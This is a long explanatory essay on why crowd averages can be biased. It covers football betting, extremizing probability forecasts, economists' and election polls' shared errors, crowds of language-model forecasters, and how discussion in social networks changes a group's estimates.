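Gamblers on American football usually bet against a point spread, a handicap that the stronger team (the favourite) has to overcome. Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*, a blog post by the psychologist Joseph Simmons, gives the example of New England playing Pittsburgh with a spread of 6.5 points. A bet on New England paid only if the team won by 7 or more. According to Simmons, bookmakers mainly try to set the spread so that each side has an even chance.

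When the point spread gives each team an even chance of winning the bet, a crowd that always bets on favourites is right half the time, so its bias does not show. Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, therefore used spreads that put favourites at a disadvantage. Football fans wagered more than $20,000 on professional games over a season. A wise crowd would have bet mostly on the underdogs, but these fans predicted favourites more often, even when they knew that the spreads were set against favourites.

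Simmons's explanation is that people first form an impression of which team will win, which is an easier question than the one they were asked. Favourites usually win, so that impression is usually of the favourite winning, and people rarely abandon it. Someone may expect New England to win by 4 points, which makes Pittsburgh the right bet, and still choose New England. If so, bettors' beliefs about the game can be sound, and they make the error when they turn those beliefs into a choice. That would explain why a warning about the spread had so little effect.

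The lean towards favourites grew as the season went on. This counts against the idea that practice removes a crowd's bias, which Perry-Coste used to explain the accurate guesses at Plymouth. Simmons and colleagues suggest that the bettors took wins as confirmation of their intuition and put losses down to something else. The form of the feedback may matter too. A bettor learns only whether the bet won, whereas a cattle man who guesses 1,100 pounds and learns that the ox weighed 1,197 knows the size and direction of his error. Over 239 bets, chance alone typically moves a success rate by about 3 percentage points in either direction, so someone who wins 45 per cent of them has little reason to suspect a bias.

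Better-educated bettors can also be biased towards favourites. Simmons entered a contest at the Wharton business school in which each contestant made 239 predictions over 16 weeks. All his colleagues there picked significantly more favourites than underdogs. Simmons used a statistical model for all his predictions and won.

The experiment exaggerated a situation that real gamblers may already face. Levitt (2002), in *How Do Markets Function?*, found that bookmakers predict games better than their customers do and set prices that exploit the customers' biases. If so, the spread is not quite an even bet, and people who follow their first impression lose money as a result.

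A larger crowd of gamblers can also be more biased. *NFL Betting Biases, Profitable Strategies, and the Wisdom of the Crowd* found that the share of wagers on the favourite rises as more people bet on a game. The formulas for the error floor assumed that the mix of members stays fixed as the crowd grows. If the games that attract the most bets also attract the most casual bettors, the bias towards favourites would grow with the crowd. Shank's result fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since games with many bettors differ in other ways.

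### Asking for the score instead

When Simmons and colleagues had the crowd estimate the point difference between the teams in the same kind of games, the predictions were unbiased and better than the choices. Because people had to estimate a margin of victory, they could no longer answer the wrong question, which was simply which team would win. An organiser can compare the average estimate with the spread to choose the bet.

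Estimates aren't always better centred on the truth than choices, as the guesses about jars and population shares illustrate. But the betting experiment shows that collective bias can come as much from the question as from the people answering it. Someone who finds that a crowd is biased can try rewording the question before replacing the crowd.

Davis-Stober and colleagues later reanalysed the experiment by their own standard, which compares the crowd's expected error with that of a single selected member. They agreed that the members were biased and the crowd was inaccurate, but found that the crowd still did better than its members and was therefore wise by their definition.

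A made-up example shows how both readings can be correct. Suppose favourites beat the spread in 45 per cent of games and each bettor picks the favourite 65 per cent of the time. Picks and outcomes are both scored 1 for the favourite and 0 for the underdog. A bettor is wrong 51.5 per cent of the time, so the expected squared error is 0.515. The crowd's average pick is 0.65, which misses by 0.35 when the favourite beats the spread and by 0.65 when it doesn't. Its expected squared error is 0.29, far lower than a single bettor's.

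The crowd's average is still worse than ignoring the crowd and answering 0.5 every time, which has an error of 0.25. The majority vote is worse still. It turns a moderate lean towards the favourite into a pick of the favourite in every game, and is wrong 55 per cent of the time, more often than the average bettor. Davis-Stober and colleagues asked whether pooling beats picking one member, and it usually does, since averaging removes the scatter between members. Simmons and colleagues asked whether the crowd's predictions were any good, which is the more useful question for someone about to place a bet.

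### Why averaged probabilities are too timid

Probabilities record how sure each person is, which a yes-or-no vote does not. A forecaster can usually promise at most to be well calibrated, meaning that 70 per cent of the events to which they give a 70 per cent chance happen. Even if every forecaster in a group is well calibrated, the average of their forecasts generally is not.

Suppose an event happens half the time, and two forecasters each hold one piece of evidence that the other hasn't seen. Each piece alone justifies a forecast of either 70 or 30 per cent, and the two pieces are independent once we know whether the event happens. When both forecasters answer 70, their average is 70. But each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they justify odds of 49 to 9, or 84 per cent. If a third such forecaster also answers 70, the odds rise to 343 to 27, or 93 per cent, while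 the average stays at 70.

The same is true of well-calibrated forecasters in general. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let p_i be the forecast of member i. Good calibration implies that the covariance of p_i with Y equals the variance of p_i. Averaging over the members, the covariance of the mean forecast p̄ with Y equals the average variance of the individual forecasts. By the same algebra as in the diversity prediction theorem, that average variance is the variance of p̄ plus D, the expected diversity of the forecasts. The slope of the line that best predicts the outcome from the mean forecast is therefore

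Cov(p̄, Y) / Var(p̄) = 1 + D / Var(p̄)

If the forecasters ever disagree, D is positive and the slope is above one. This means that when the mean forecast is 10 points above the event's usual frequency, the event's actual frequency is, on average, more than 10 points above it. In the example of two forecasters, the usual frequency is 50% and the slope is 1.72. When their mean forecast is 70%, which is 20 points above usual, the event happens about 84% of the time, which is 34 points above usual.

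Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, attribute the fact that averaged probabilities are not extreme enough to this kind of difference in information. Averaging suits measurement noise, when everyone has seen the same evidence imperfectly. When forecasters have different evidence, the group's forecast should combine it all. Each forecaster is right to be cautious given only their own evidence, but the average is too cautious for the group's combined evidence, as it is when guesses are pulled towards an expected value.

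### Extremizing, and when it backfires

The standard remedy is to push the average away from 50 per cent, which forecasters call extremizing. A common way is to raise the average's odds to a power a above 1, which is the same as multiplying its log odds by a. With a = 2, an average of 70 per cent, or odds of 7 to 3, becomes odds of 49 to 9, or 84 per cent. This is exactly the right probability for the two forecasters with separate evidence.

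If two forecasters who both say 70% have read the same report, the second forecast adds nothing, so the correct answer is still 70% and raising it to 84% is overconfident. The right amount of extremizing therefore depends on how much the members' information overlaps, which is the main result of Satopää and colleagues' model. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), the average of a team that works closely together needs little extremizing, while the average of forecasts from widely different sources needs a lot. The paper also shows that the problem extends to forecasts of quantities as well as probabilities, and that an average is underconfident even with the best weights.

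Pushing an average forecast away from 50 per cent makes sense only if the event was an even bet before anyone saw evidence. Otherwise, the push should be away from the event's usual frequency. Suppose an event happens 10 per cent of the time, and two forecasters with separate evidence both say 20 per cent. Each forecaster's evidence multiplies the odds by 2.25, so the pooled forecast is 36 per cent. Squaring the odds of their average pushes it away from 50 per cent and gives about 6 per cent, which is lower than the usual frequency even though both forecasters had evidence that the event was more likely.

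Extremizing does the most harm when the crowd is on the wrong side. If a crowd gives 70 per cent to a set of events of which only 40 per cent happen, its average is 30 points too high. With a = 2 the forecast becomes 84 per cent and the error 44 points, so the squared distance from the true frequency more than doubles, from 0.09 to 0.20. Multiplying the log odds amplifies any shared bias as well as the information. The forecasts alone can't be used to tell whether members have separate good evidence or a shared misconception, because either crowd can average 70 per cent. Some methods ask members to predict one another's answers to get extra clues.

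Platt scaling, a widely used correction, treats timidity and lean as separate faults:

corrected log odds = a × (log odds of the forecast) + b

The slope a stretches the forecasts, and the intercept b shifts them all in one direction. For the crowd that says 70 when the answer is 40, keeping a at 1 and setting b to −1.25 corrects the error. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses this formula for an AI forecasting system. For a benchmark with nine sources of questions, it adds a separate shift for each source, so that bias on one kind of question need not distort the forecasts on others. Both a and b have to be estimated from forecasts whose outcomes are already known.

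*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on another AI system, found that averaging several independent forecasts was hard to improve on with other ways of combining them. Applying Platt scaling to the average then brought the system level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

Even a well-chosen correction can't supply knowledge the crowd lacks. *Kairosis* (2024) describes a method that detects shifts in opinion on the forecasting site Metaculus and adjusts its aggregate forecast to match. In some of the questions the paper examines closely, the method detected a shift that proved correct. In others, the crowd moved toward the wrong answer, often because uncertain forecasters had overreacted to news, and the aggregate moved with it.

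Prediction markets on personal goals show that a shift can achieve little. In these markets people trade on whether somebody will do what they have set out to do, and *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that the prices lean towards yes. Most of the buying by people other than the goal-setter came from strangers, who stood to gain from being accurate. In markets about outside events, strangers brought prices down towards the true frequency. On a market's first day, their trades moved prices only about half as far towards the outcome in markets on personal goals as in markets about outside events.

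A statistical correction learned from earlier markets recovered little of the lost accuracy. If the price is 70 per cent for everyone and half of them succeed, lowering every price to 50 per cent removes the bias, but the expected squared error falls only from 0.29 to 0.25, because the prices still don't distinguish those who will succeed from those who won't. *Crowds Believe in You* attributes most of the shortfall to this weakness and suggests that the missing information is known only to the person who set the goal.

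## Are averages of economic, election and AI forecasts centred on the outcome?

Unlike strangers guessing the contents of a jar, professional forecasters study their subject, forecast regularly and soon learn the outcome, so they have many chances to notice and correct a lasting bias. Their records also cover hundreds of questions, so researchers can check whether a bias persists or changes direction from one question to the next.

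### Economists' forecasts

The largest tests use the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters. Reia and Fontanari found that in 85 per cent of their 8,650 sets of forecasts the mean missed by more than scatter alone could explain. For each set, they imagined a crowd with the same number of members N and the same variance δ, but centred on the outcome G. The chance that such a crowd's mean would miss by at least as much as the economists' mean ḡ is

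p = 2 × (1 − Φ(|ḡ − G| / √(δ/N)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They also simulated these unbiased crowds, whose means came about ten times closer to the outcome than the economists' means did. A survey has about 37 participants, so the standard error of the mean is about a sixth of the spread between individual forecasts. A miss ten times larger than scatter predicts is therefore bigger than the spread itself, and nearly all the economists must often have erred on the same side.

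That explains why the average does only moderately well against its own members. If everyone errs on the same side, the mean is closer to the outcome than the forecasts beyond it and further away than the forecasts between it and the outcome, and each group contains roughly half of the members. For nominal GDP, the mean beat most participants in 73 per cent of surveys about the current quarter, 71 per cent of those about two quarters ahead and 66 per cent of those about four quarters ahead. In the other surveys, about 30 per cent, a forecaster picked at random was more likely than not to beat the mean. The mean is still a better choice than a random forecaster, because nobody knows in advance which surveys those will be and, by the diversity prediction theorem, the mean has the smaller expected squared error.

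The same test gives mixed results for ordinary people. Reia and Fontanari could not reject the assumption of unbiased estimates for a crowd judging the length of a paper strip, but could easily reject it for a crowd guessing the number of candies in a jar. They conclude that a task must be easy for laypeople's estimates to be unbiased.

Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, extended the work to 15,455 contests on 20 indicators and tried a different test. They argued that if errors scatter evenly around the truth, a skewed set of forecasts is one whose errors have failed to cancel, so the mean of a more skewed set should have a larger error. The correlation between the size of the skew and the error of the mean was only 0.03. They took this as debunking the idea that unbiased errors explain the crowd's accuracy.

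The conclusion does not follow from that test. When forecasts follow a bell curve, the error of their mean is statistically independent of how they scatter around it, so the correlation between skew and error would be near zero even if the economists were unbiased. It would also be near zero if they shared a bias, because a shared bias leaves the skew unchanged. Reia and Fontanari's own simulations support this. The rank correlation between skew and error for nominal GDP was 0.008, −0.03 and −0.12 at the three horizons for real economists, and −0.09, 0.06 and 0.02 for simulated unbiased ones.

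The sizes of the errors in the 2022 paper are better evidence. The mean forecast missed by 20 per cent of the true value on average, and a randomly chosen economist missed by 22 per cent. With about 35 independent and unbiased forecasters, averaging would have cut 22 per cent to about 4. Since it cut the error only to 20, roughly four-fifths of a typical economist's squared error must be common to the group, which is close to the floor that Diebold, Mora and Shin found for forecasts of growth. (A few contests with enormous percentage errors inflate both averages. In 58 per cent of contests the mean was within 5 per cent of the outcome.)

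The economists' forecasts were still useful. A standard statistical method that extrapolates from the previous 12 quarters missed by 31 per cent on average. The best forecaster in each contest, whom nobody could have identified beforehand, missed by 15 per cent.

Using the median instead of the mean made almost no difference to accuracy, and the median was closer to the outcome in 50.4 per cent of contests. The median matched or beat at least half of the participants every time, but any median does this. If the outcome lies above the median, every forecast below the median is further away, and the reverse holds if the outcome lies below. Almost any crowd would therefore count as wise in a study that only requires its median to beat most individual guesses.

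These tests show that the average is usually off centre, but not that economists have a lasting, predictable bias. Surprises that all of them missed, such as a sudden recession, would produce the same pattern.

### The evidence people choose to look at

Forecasters who read the same reports tend to make the same errors. On 8 and 9 December 2021, Atwell and Twyman (2023, *Metawisdom of the Crowd*) asked 947 Americans to estimate the inflation rate for November, which the government published on 10 December as 6.8 per cent. Some participants saw no aid, and others saw one of three: a chart from a statistical model that pointed to about 7 per cent, a Federal Reserve summary of economic conditions, or a chart of food, energy and other prices. The researchers either assigned an aid at random or let people choose.

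| Group | Mean estimate | Average member's squared error | Diversity | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 5.14 | 13.44 | 10.69 | 2.75 |
| One aid, assigned at random | 8.66 | 34.93 | 31.46 | 3.47 |
| One aid, chosen freely | 7.97 | 22.53 | 21.15 | 1.38 |
| One or more aids, chosen freely | 7.80 | 15.38 | 14.37 | 1.01 |

None of the four crowds was centred on the truth, as people guessed too low without help and too high with it. Assigning aids at random made the crowd slightly worse than giving it nothing, mainly because people who saw the price chart estimated 11.25 per cent on average. Letting people choose their own aids reduced the error, an effect Atwell and Twyman call metawisdom, meaning that the crowd is wise in choosing its information as well as in using it.

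They attribute metawisdom to diverse errors, which come from people using different aids. The inflation figures better fit the explanation that people gave better answers with an aid they had chosen than others gave with the same aid when it was assigned. Diversity was lower when people chose their aids than when the researchers assigned them, and the crowd improved because the members' own errors fell even more. People did not choose better aids. More than half took the chart from the statistical model, and fewer than one in five took the Federal Reserve summary, which had produced the most accurate crowd. If the people who chose each aid had answered as the randomly assigned people did, their overall mean would have been 8.68, no better than 8.66.

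Cancelling errors mattered more in Atwell and Twyman's other experiment, where 1,198 people estimated the number of candies in a bowl that held 488. The crowd with randomly assigned aids averaged 430, which was 58 too low, and the crowd whose members each chose one aid averaged 527, which was 39 too high. Within the second crowd, people who used a picture with a ruler averaged 311, while users of the other two aids averaged 512 and 578, so the crowd's mean depended on how many people picked each aid.

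### Splitting a forecaster's error into bias, information and noise

Forecasting tournaments supply hundreds of yes-or-no questions with known answers. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, used such a record to estimate how much of people's error is persistent bias, which they distinguish from information and noise. In their example, forecasters give the chance that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. A forecaster who has seen the first toss answers 0 or 50 per cent, and this variation reflects information. One who has seen it but wrongly thinks that heads comes up 60 per cent of the time answers 0 or 60 per cent. These answers average 30 per cent instead of 25, and the difference is bias. One who has mistakenly looked at an unrelated toss also answers 0 or 50 per cent, but this variation is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

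The full model supposes that every event has a hidden score Z*, the sum of everything that makes the event more or less likely, and that the event happens if the score is above zero. The score follows a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a mean μ* that fits how often such events happen. A forecaster has only a reading Z of the score, and the three quantities are

- bias: μ = mean of Z − mean of Z*
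- information: γ = covariance of Z and Z*
- noise: δ = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

Information runs from 0 for a forecaster who knows nothing relevant to 1 for one who knows everything. The model assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. They therefore treat the part of the score they cannot see as a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 − γ, and report

p = Φ(Z / √(1 − γ))

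Without that assumption nobody could estimate the three parts separately, because a forecaster who knew about a bias would already have removed it.

The data come from a tournament that a research agency of the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015, in which thousands of volunteers for the Good Judgment Project forecast political and economic events. Satopää and colleagues worded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, and analysed forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows their estimates for three groups on the same 140 questions. The answer to about 20 per cent of these questions was "yes".

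| Group | Bias | Information | Noise | Brier score | Average forecast implied by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without training | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.02 | 0.19 | 37% |
| Trained teams | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 31% |
| Superforecasters | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 21% |

The last column follows from the model. A reported probability is the chance that Z plus an independent bell curve of variance 1 − γ comes out above zero. Z itself has variance γ + δ, so the two variances add up to 1 + δ, and the average forecast over many questions is

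Φ((μ* + μ) / √(1 + δ))

Forecasts with no bias and no noise would average 20 per cent, the true frequency of the changes. Untrained individuals gave an average forecast of 37 per cent, about 17 points too high, and asking more untrained people would not have removed this error.

Only about half of that excess comes from what the model calls bias. With the bias set to zero and the noise kept, the average forecast is still 28 per cent. Noise raises the average here because probabilities cannot go below 0. Suppose the right forecast is 10 per cent, and one forecaster reads the hidden score one unit too high while another reads it one unit too low. They report 39 per cent and 1 per cent, which average 20 per cent. The errors cancel in the hidden score but not in the probabilities, so a crowd with centred readings can still give an average forecast that is off centre.

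Superforecasters, the top 2 per cent of each year's forecasters, were close to centred a month before the outcome. But about ten days before questions closed, their average forecast fell below the true frequency of change, and they were more biased than ordinary teams. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters were trying to finish first. Someone who believes an event has a 5 per cent chance will score slightly better almost every time by reporting 0.5 per cent, but risks a large penalty if the event happens.

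For untrained individuals, removing all noise would have cut the expected Brier score by about half, removing all bias would have cut it by a quarter to a third, and supplying the missing information would have removed the rest. These figures are averages over all six orders in which the changes could be made, because the effect of changing one part depends on the level of the others. The project designed its training in probabilistic reasoning partly to reduce bias, but the training left individuals' bias almost unchanged (0.46 against 0.45) and lowered their noise from 0.91 to 0.70.

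This ranking of causes applies to individual forecasters, and pooling changes it. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same team, treated each method of combining the tournament forecasts as a forecaster with its own bias, information and noise. Simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, whereas prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and drew out more information. Averaging helps a great deal because noise is the largest part of one person's error. The error left after averaging a large crowd's forecasts is mostly bias and missing information, and adding more members does little to reduce either.

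An organiser can avoid part of the distortion from noise by converting each probability to its position on the bell curve, averaging those positions and converting the result back. In the example with forecasts of 39 and 1 per cent, this gives the correct 10 per cent. If both readings had been 0.36 too high, as the untrained individuals' were on average, the same method would give about 18 per cent.

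### The error that all polls of one race share

Newspapers and websites average the polls of a race, so the polls form a crowd, even though each poll is already an average. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared the results of 608 state-level American races between 1998 and 2014 with 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of those races. Over all races together, the errors in the Republican share of the two-party vote were centred close to zero, so on average the polls favoured neither party. But the typical error was 3.5 percentage points, about twice what the published margins of error imply. Intervals that should have contained the result 95 per cent of the time did so for 73 per cent of Senate polls, 74 per cent of polls for governor and 88 per cent of presidential polls.

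Two explanations fit those facts. Each poll could be unbiased but noisier than its margin suggests, or the polls of each race could miss together, in a direction that varies between races. The average of a race's polls distinguishes between the two, because averaging would remove independent noise and leave a common miss. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues modelled the result y of each poll as a draw from a bell curve with mean p and variance σ², where

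logit(p) = logit(v) + α + βt

σ² = p(1 − p)/n + τ²

Here v is the actual vote share and logit is the logarithm of the odds. α is the error common to all polls of the race, β lets that error change with t, the time of the poll relative to election day, n is the number of respondents, and τ² is scatter beyond what random sampling produces. Each race had about seven polls on average, too few for separate estimates, so the model estimates all races for the same type of office together, and the estimates for races with few polls draw on data from the others.

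The average size of the shared error was 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races. The same model estimated only 0.2 points when it was run on simulated polls with no shared error, so the method creates little of this bias. Publishing more polls doesn't reduce the shared error. A single voter's choice has a standard deviation of about 50 points, so by the formula V/b̄², the average of an unlimited number of polls with a shared error of 2.1 points is only as accurate as one unbiased random sample of about 570 people. An error of 2.1 points in a candidate's share is an error of 4.2 points in the lead, enough to reverse the predicted winner of many close races.

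Polling firms err in the same direction because they have trouble reaching the same kinds of people, use similar rules to guess who will vote, and correct for refusals with similar methods. A surge in turnout that none of those rules anticipated moves the result away from every poll at once. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post about the study, notes that the usual margin of error leaves out errors in whom a poll can reach, who replies and how they answer. The shared error did not grow between 1998 and 2014, even though response rates fell from 36 per cent in 1998 to 9 per cent in 2012.

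Errors are also correlated across races. The shared error in a state's Senate race had a correlation of 0.50 with the error in its presidential race and 0.45 with the error in its race for governor. In 2016 the polls understated Donald Trump's support in many states at once. On the day before the vote, *The New York Times* gave Hillary Clinton an 85 per cent chance of winning. Trump beat the forecasts by only about 2 points, but in nearly all the key states.

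Polls are a safer guide to changes in support than to its level, because a constant shared error cancels when one poll average is subtracted from another. Modern forecasting models try to allow for the error in levels. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025) describes a model that includes a term for errors shared by all polls, with an expected value of zero before the election. This term widens the range of possible results without moving its centre, which is appropriate only if nobody can predict the direction of the next polling error.

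### Polls of the 2024 presidential election

The 2024 polls came closer to the result than those of 2016 and 2020, according to *Polling Accuracy*, a page by the American Association for Public Opinion Research. But they again understated Republican votes relative to Democratic ones. *So, how did the polls do in 2024?*, a review published with new pollster ratings, described their performance as "decidedly mixed".

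The 2024 polls agreed with one another unusually well, especially in swing states. Some observers suspected firms of herding, or adjusting their results to match their competitors'. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025) found no evidence of herding. Its comparison of the polls with post-election studies suggests that they overestimated support for Kamala Harris among Hispanic voters. Whatever caused the agreement, readers who took it as a sign of accuracy would have been too confident, just as they would be if they trusted a narrow interval around a biased mean.

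Brookings' *The polls underestimated Trump's support again* (2024) points out that the final averages were too low for Trump but did not overestimate Harris's support. Suppose the polls average 48 per cent for Harris and 47 for Trump, with 5 per cent undecided, and the result is 48 to 50. The polls have Harris's figure exactly right but overstate her share of the two-party vote by 1.5 points. Either the undecided voters went mostly to Trump, or some of his supporters never answered the polls. Brookings concludes that current polling methods are poorly suited to measuring the kinds of voters to whom Trump has a distinctive appeal.

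That would make the error a lasting bias, at least while Trump was on the ballot. The record of misses is thin evidence by itself, because three errors in the same direction happen by chance one time in four if each direction is equally likely. Chooi (2026) provides evidence about the mechanism from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 people. The method comes from a 2018 paper by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng and needs only a short derivation. Let R be 1 for people who answered the survey and 0 for everyone else, let Y be 1 for Trump voters and 0 for others, and let f be the fraction of the population that answered. Trump's share among respondents is the average of R × Y divided by f, so

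survey share − true share = Cov(R, Y) / f

Writing the covariance as a correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, √(f(1 − f)) for R and σ for Y, gives

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

In a random sample, the size of ρ is typically about one divided by the square root of the population. Chooi estimates ρ at −0.0030 for Trump voters in 2024 and −0.0045 in 2016. Even a correlation this close to zero causes a large error when the sample is a small part of the population. In a state with 15 million voters and 6,000 respondents, √((1 − f)/f) is 50 and σ is about 0.5, so a ρ of −0.0030 makes the poll's estimate of Trump's share 7.5 points too low. A random sample of 44 people would typically have an error as large. This agrees with Chooi's finding that the effective sample size fell by more than 99 per cent in the largest states.

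The formula also explains why the errors increased with the size of the state. With the same number of respondents and the same ρ, quadrupling the population doubles the error. Weighting the answers can help, and AAPOR reports that many more firms began to weight by education after 2016. But weighting removes only the part of the error that traits such as education explain. If Trump voters are less willing to answer than other people with the same education, the weighted polls still underrepresent them.

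### Crowds of language models

In a 2024 study, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues pooled forecasts by 12 language models on 31 yes-or-no questions and compared them with forecasts by 925 people in a tournament. The two crowds did not differ significantly in accuracy. The questions resolved almost evenly between yes and no, but the models' average forecast was significantly above 50 per cent, so the models shared a bias towards yes.

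A crowd can be biased in this way and still match a good competitor, because a bias adds only its square to the Brier score. If forecasts average 57 per cent for events that happen half the time, the bias adds about 0.005, compared with a score of 0.25 for answering 50 per cent every time. A comparison on 31 questions could not have detected a difference that small. The result shows that the crowd of models was useful, but it is weak evidence on whether the crowd's average was centred on the outcome.

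People often lean the same way. The untrained volunteers in the Good Judgment Project overestimated how often things change, and traders in markets on personal goals pushed prices too high. Pooling models with people might therefore leave much of the lean in place. A more direct approach is to ask a model both whether an event will happen and whether it won't. If the true chance is even and the model leans 7 points towards yes, it will answer 57 per cent to both questions. The second answer implies a 43 per cent chance of the event, and the average of 57 and 43 is 50.

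Arbuzov describes the same idea for models that judge which of two texts is better. Judging each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, cancels a preference for whichever text comes first but not a preference for longer texts, because the swap doesn't change their length. Reversing a question therefore removes a bias only if the reversal flips the direction of the bias. A mistaken belief about the event itself, such as an outdated fact that many models learned from the same websites, remains however the question is worded.

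Shared errors limit what a mixture of models can do. Juries drawn from several families of models agree with human raters better than one strong judge does, but Arbuzov also cites evidence that the errors of different models are correlated, which limits a panel of models just as it does a panel of people with similar training. In a simulated contest among 20 models, Arbuzov found that adding judges corrected the winner's overstated score only up to a limit set by the errors the judges shared. Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests of small models, where bias accounted for most of the error, suggest that this limit can be severe for questions about quantities.

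Asking one model repeatedly removes even less, because all its answers share the same bias. The size of that bias depends partly on the model's training. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares versions of a model trained with different proper scoring rules, reward formulas that give the best expected score to an honest probability. It applies the decomposition into bias, information and noise to forecasts pooled from five attempts at each question.

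All the rules reward honesty, but they improved forecasts in different ways. Training on the Brier score added the most information and changed noise very little. Beta(2,8) reduced bias the most, and a logarithmic rule reduced noise by a comparatively large amount. Two others, including Beta(8,8), added noise that offset part of their gains. A developer who plans to pool many answers from one model has good reason to prefer a rule that reduces bias or adds information, because pooling can average out much of the noise but not the bias.

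## Does discussion correct a biased crowd or make it worse?

In DeGroot's model, a large group that talks until it agrees ends up at the truth plus the average of its members' biases, weighted by their influence. Discussion therefore improves a biased crowd's average only if it shifts influence towards members whose errors offset the crowd's bias. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether real exchanges of opinion do this.

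### Agreement without accuracy

The best-known warning comes from an experiment at ETH Zürich by Lorenz and colleagues. The 144 students took part in twelve sessions of twelve, each alone at a computer in a cubicle. They answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders registered in 2006, and answered each question five times. On two questions they learned nothing about the other students' answers, on two they saw the group's average before each new answer, and on two they saw every individual answer. The researchers paid for answers within 40 per cent of the truth, and more for answers within 20 or 10 per cent, but paid nothing for agreeing with the group.

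Lorenz and colleagues found that students who saw other people's answers moved closer together, but their groups' collective error did not fall significantly. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's answers. To measure this, the researchers counted the answers on each side of the truth and took the smaller number, which is 6 in a balanced group of twelve and 0 if everyone errs in the same direction. Seeing others' answers lowered this number by about one, yet the students became more confident.

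According to the paper's title, social influence can "undermine" the wisdom of crowds, but the results also imply that the students' own answers improved. Seeing other answers left the group's average roughly where it was. By the diversity prediction theorem, if diversity falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the members' average squared error must fall by as much as the diversity does.

The result also depends on which average we look at. The mean of the first answers was too high on all six questions, by between 59 and 1,357 per cent. The geometric mean, which Lorenz and colleagues used to measure the group's error, was too low on all six, by between 12 and 55 per cent. Showing people the ordinary mean pulls the geometric mean upwards. Suppose four people guess 100, 100, 100 and 700, and the truth is 200. Their mean is 250 and geometric mean 163. If everyone moves halfway to 250,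 the mean stays at 250, but the geometric mean rises to 225, which is closer to the truth. Lorenz and colleagues noticed a small improvement of this kind in the groups that saw the average, and warned that answers to other questions might drift differently.

### Equal networks and central people

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested whether the result depends on who listens to whom. They placed 1,040 people recruited online into 26 networks of 40. In half of the networks, everyone had four contacts. The other half were stars, in which 39 people were each connected only to one central person. Another 320 people, in eight control groups, answered alone.

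Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal, the candies in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. They first answered independently, then saw their contacts' mean answer and revised twice. For the percentages, some groups estimated the opposite, such as the share of people without hats, which gave a wider variety of distributions. The table shows how far the group's mean was from the truth, in standard deviations of the first answers.

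| Group | Error of the mean before | Error of the mean after |
|---|---|---|
| People answering alone | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Equal networks | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Stars, central person on the truth's side of the group's mean | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Stars, central person on the other side | 0.84 | 1.01 |

The equal networks improved in 12 of 13 trials, but the error of the mean fell by only 11 per cent, while the scatter of the answers fell by 43 per cent. Most of the bias remained, and the reduced scatter made it harder to see. In this respect the result matches that of Lorenz and colleagues.

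Averaging alone cannot explain the improvement. If everyone has the same number of contacts and gives their own opinion the same weight, the group's mean never changes. Suppose three people who all see each other's answers guess 80, 90 and 106 when the truth is 100. Their mean is 92. If each moves halfway to the average of the other two, they hold 89, 91.5 and 95.5, and the mean is still 92. Now suppose that the more accurate people move less, so that the person at 80 moves the whole way, the person at 90 moves halfway and the person at 106 stays put. They then hold 98, 91.5 and 106, and the mean rises to 98.5.

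People in the experiment behaved somewhat like this. Among those equally far from their contacts' average, people with larger errors revised their answers more (the correlation between error and revision size was 0.25). Accurate people therefore kept more influence on the final mean, although nobody knew who was accurate. This is a small-scale example of the covariance between influence and bias that determines where a DeGroot group settles, and here it moved the mean towards the truth.

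In the star networks, the central person helped when their estimate was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth. This held even when their estimate was further from the truth than the mean was, for the same reason that a judge who errs upwards can improve a crowd that errs downwards. The central person was on the helpful side in 30 of the 57 usable estimates, or about half. An organiser could not have done much better by choosing someone accurate on earlier questions, because a person's errors on different questions were barely correlated (0.03 to 0.04).

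Becker and colleagues conclude that groups dominated by central people become more likely to increase in error, which is true compared with the equal networks. But the figures for individual trials imply that the error of the group mean also fell slightly in the star networks, by about 0.05 standard deviations averaged over all 57 estimates. Central people did make the outcome much less predictable.

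Members of a political group often share a lean, which could make it harder for discussion to correct their errors. In *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions on which the two parties tend to answer differently. Participants saw estimates only from members of their own party, yet their answers became more accurate and the two parties' beliefs moved closer together. A group with a shared lean can still improve if the members who lean least also revise least, but the lean limits how much.

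The researchers later applied the method to medicine. In 84 group trials, 2,941 American clinicians judged seven written clinical cases, according to the Network Dynamics Group's publications page. Structured networks reduced medical errors, according to the title of the resulting paper.

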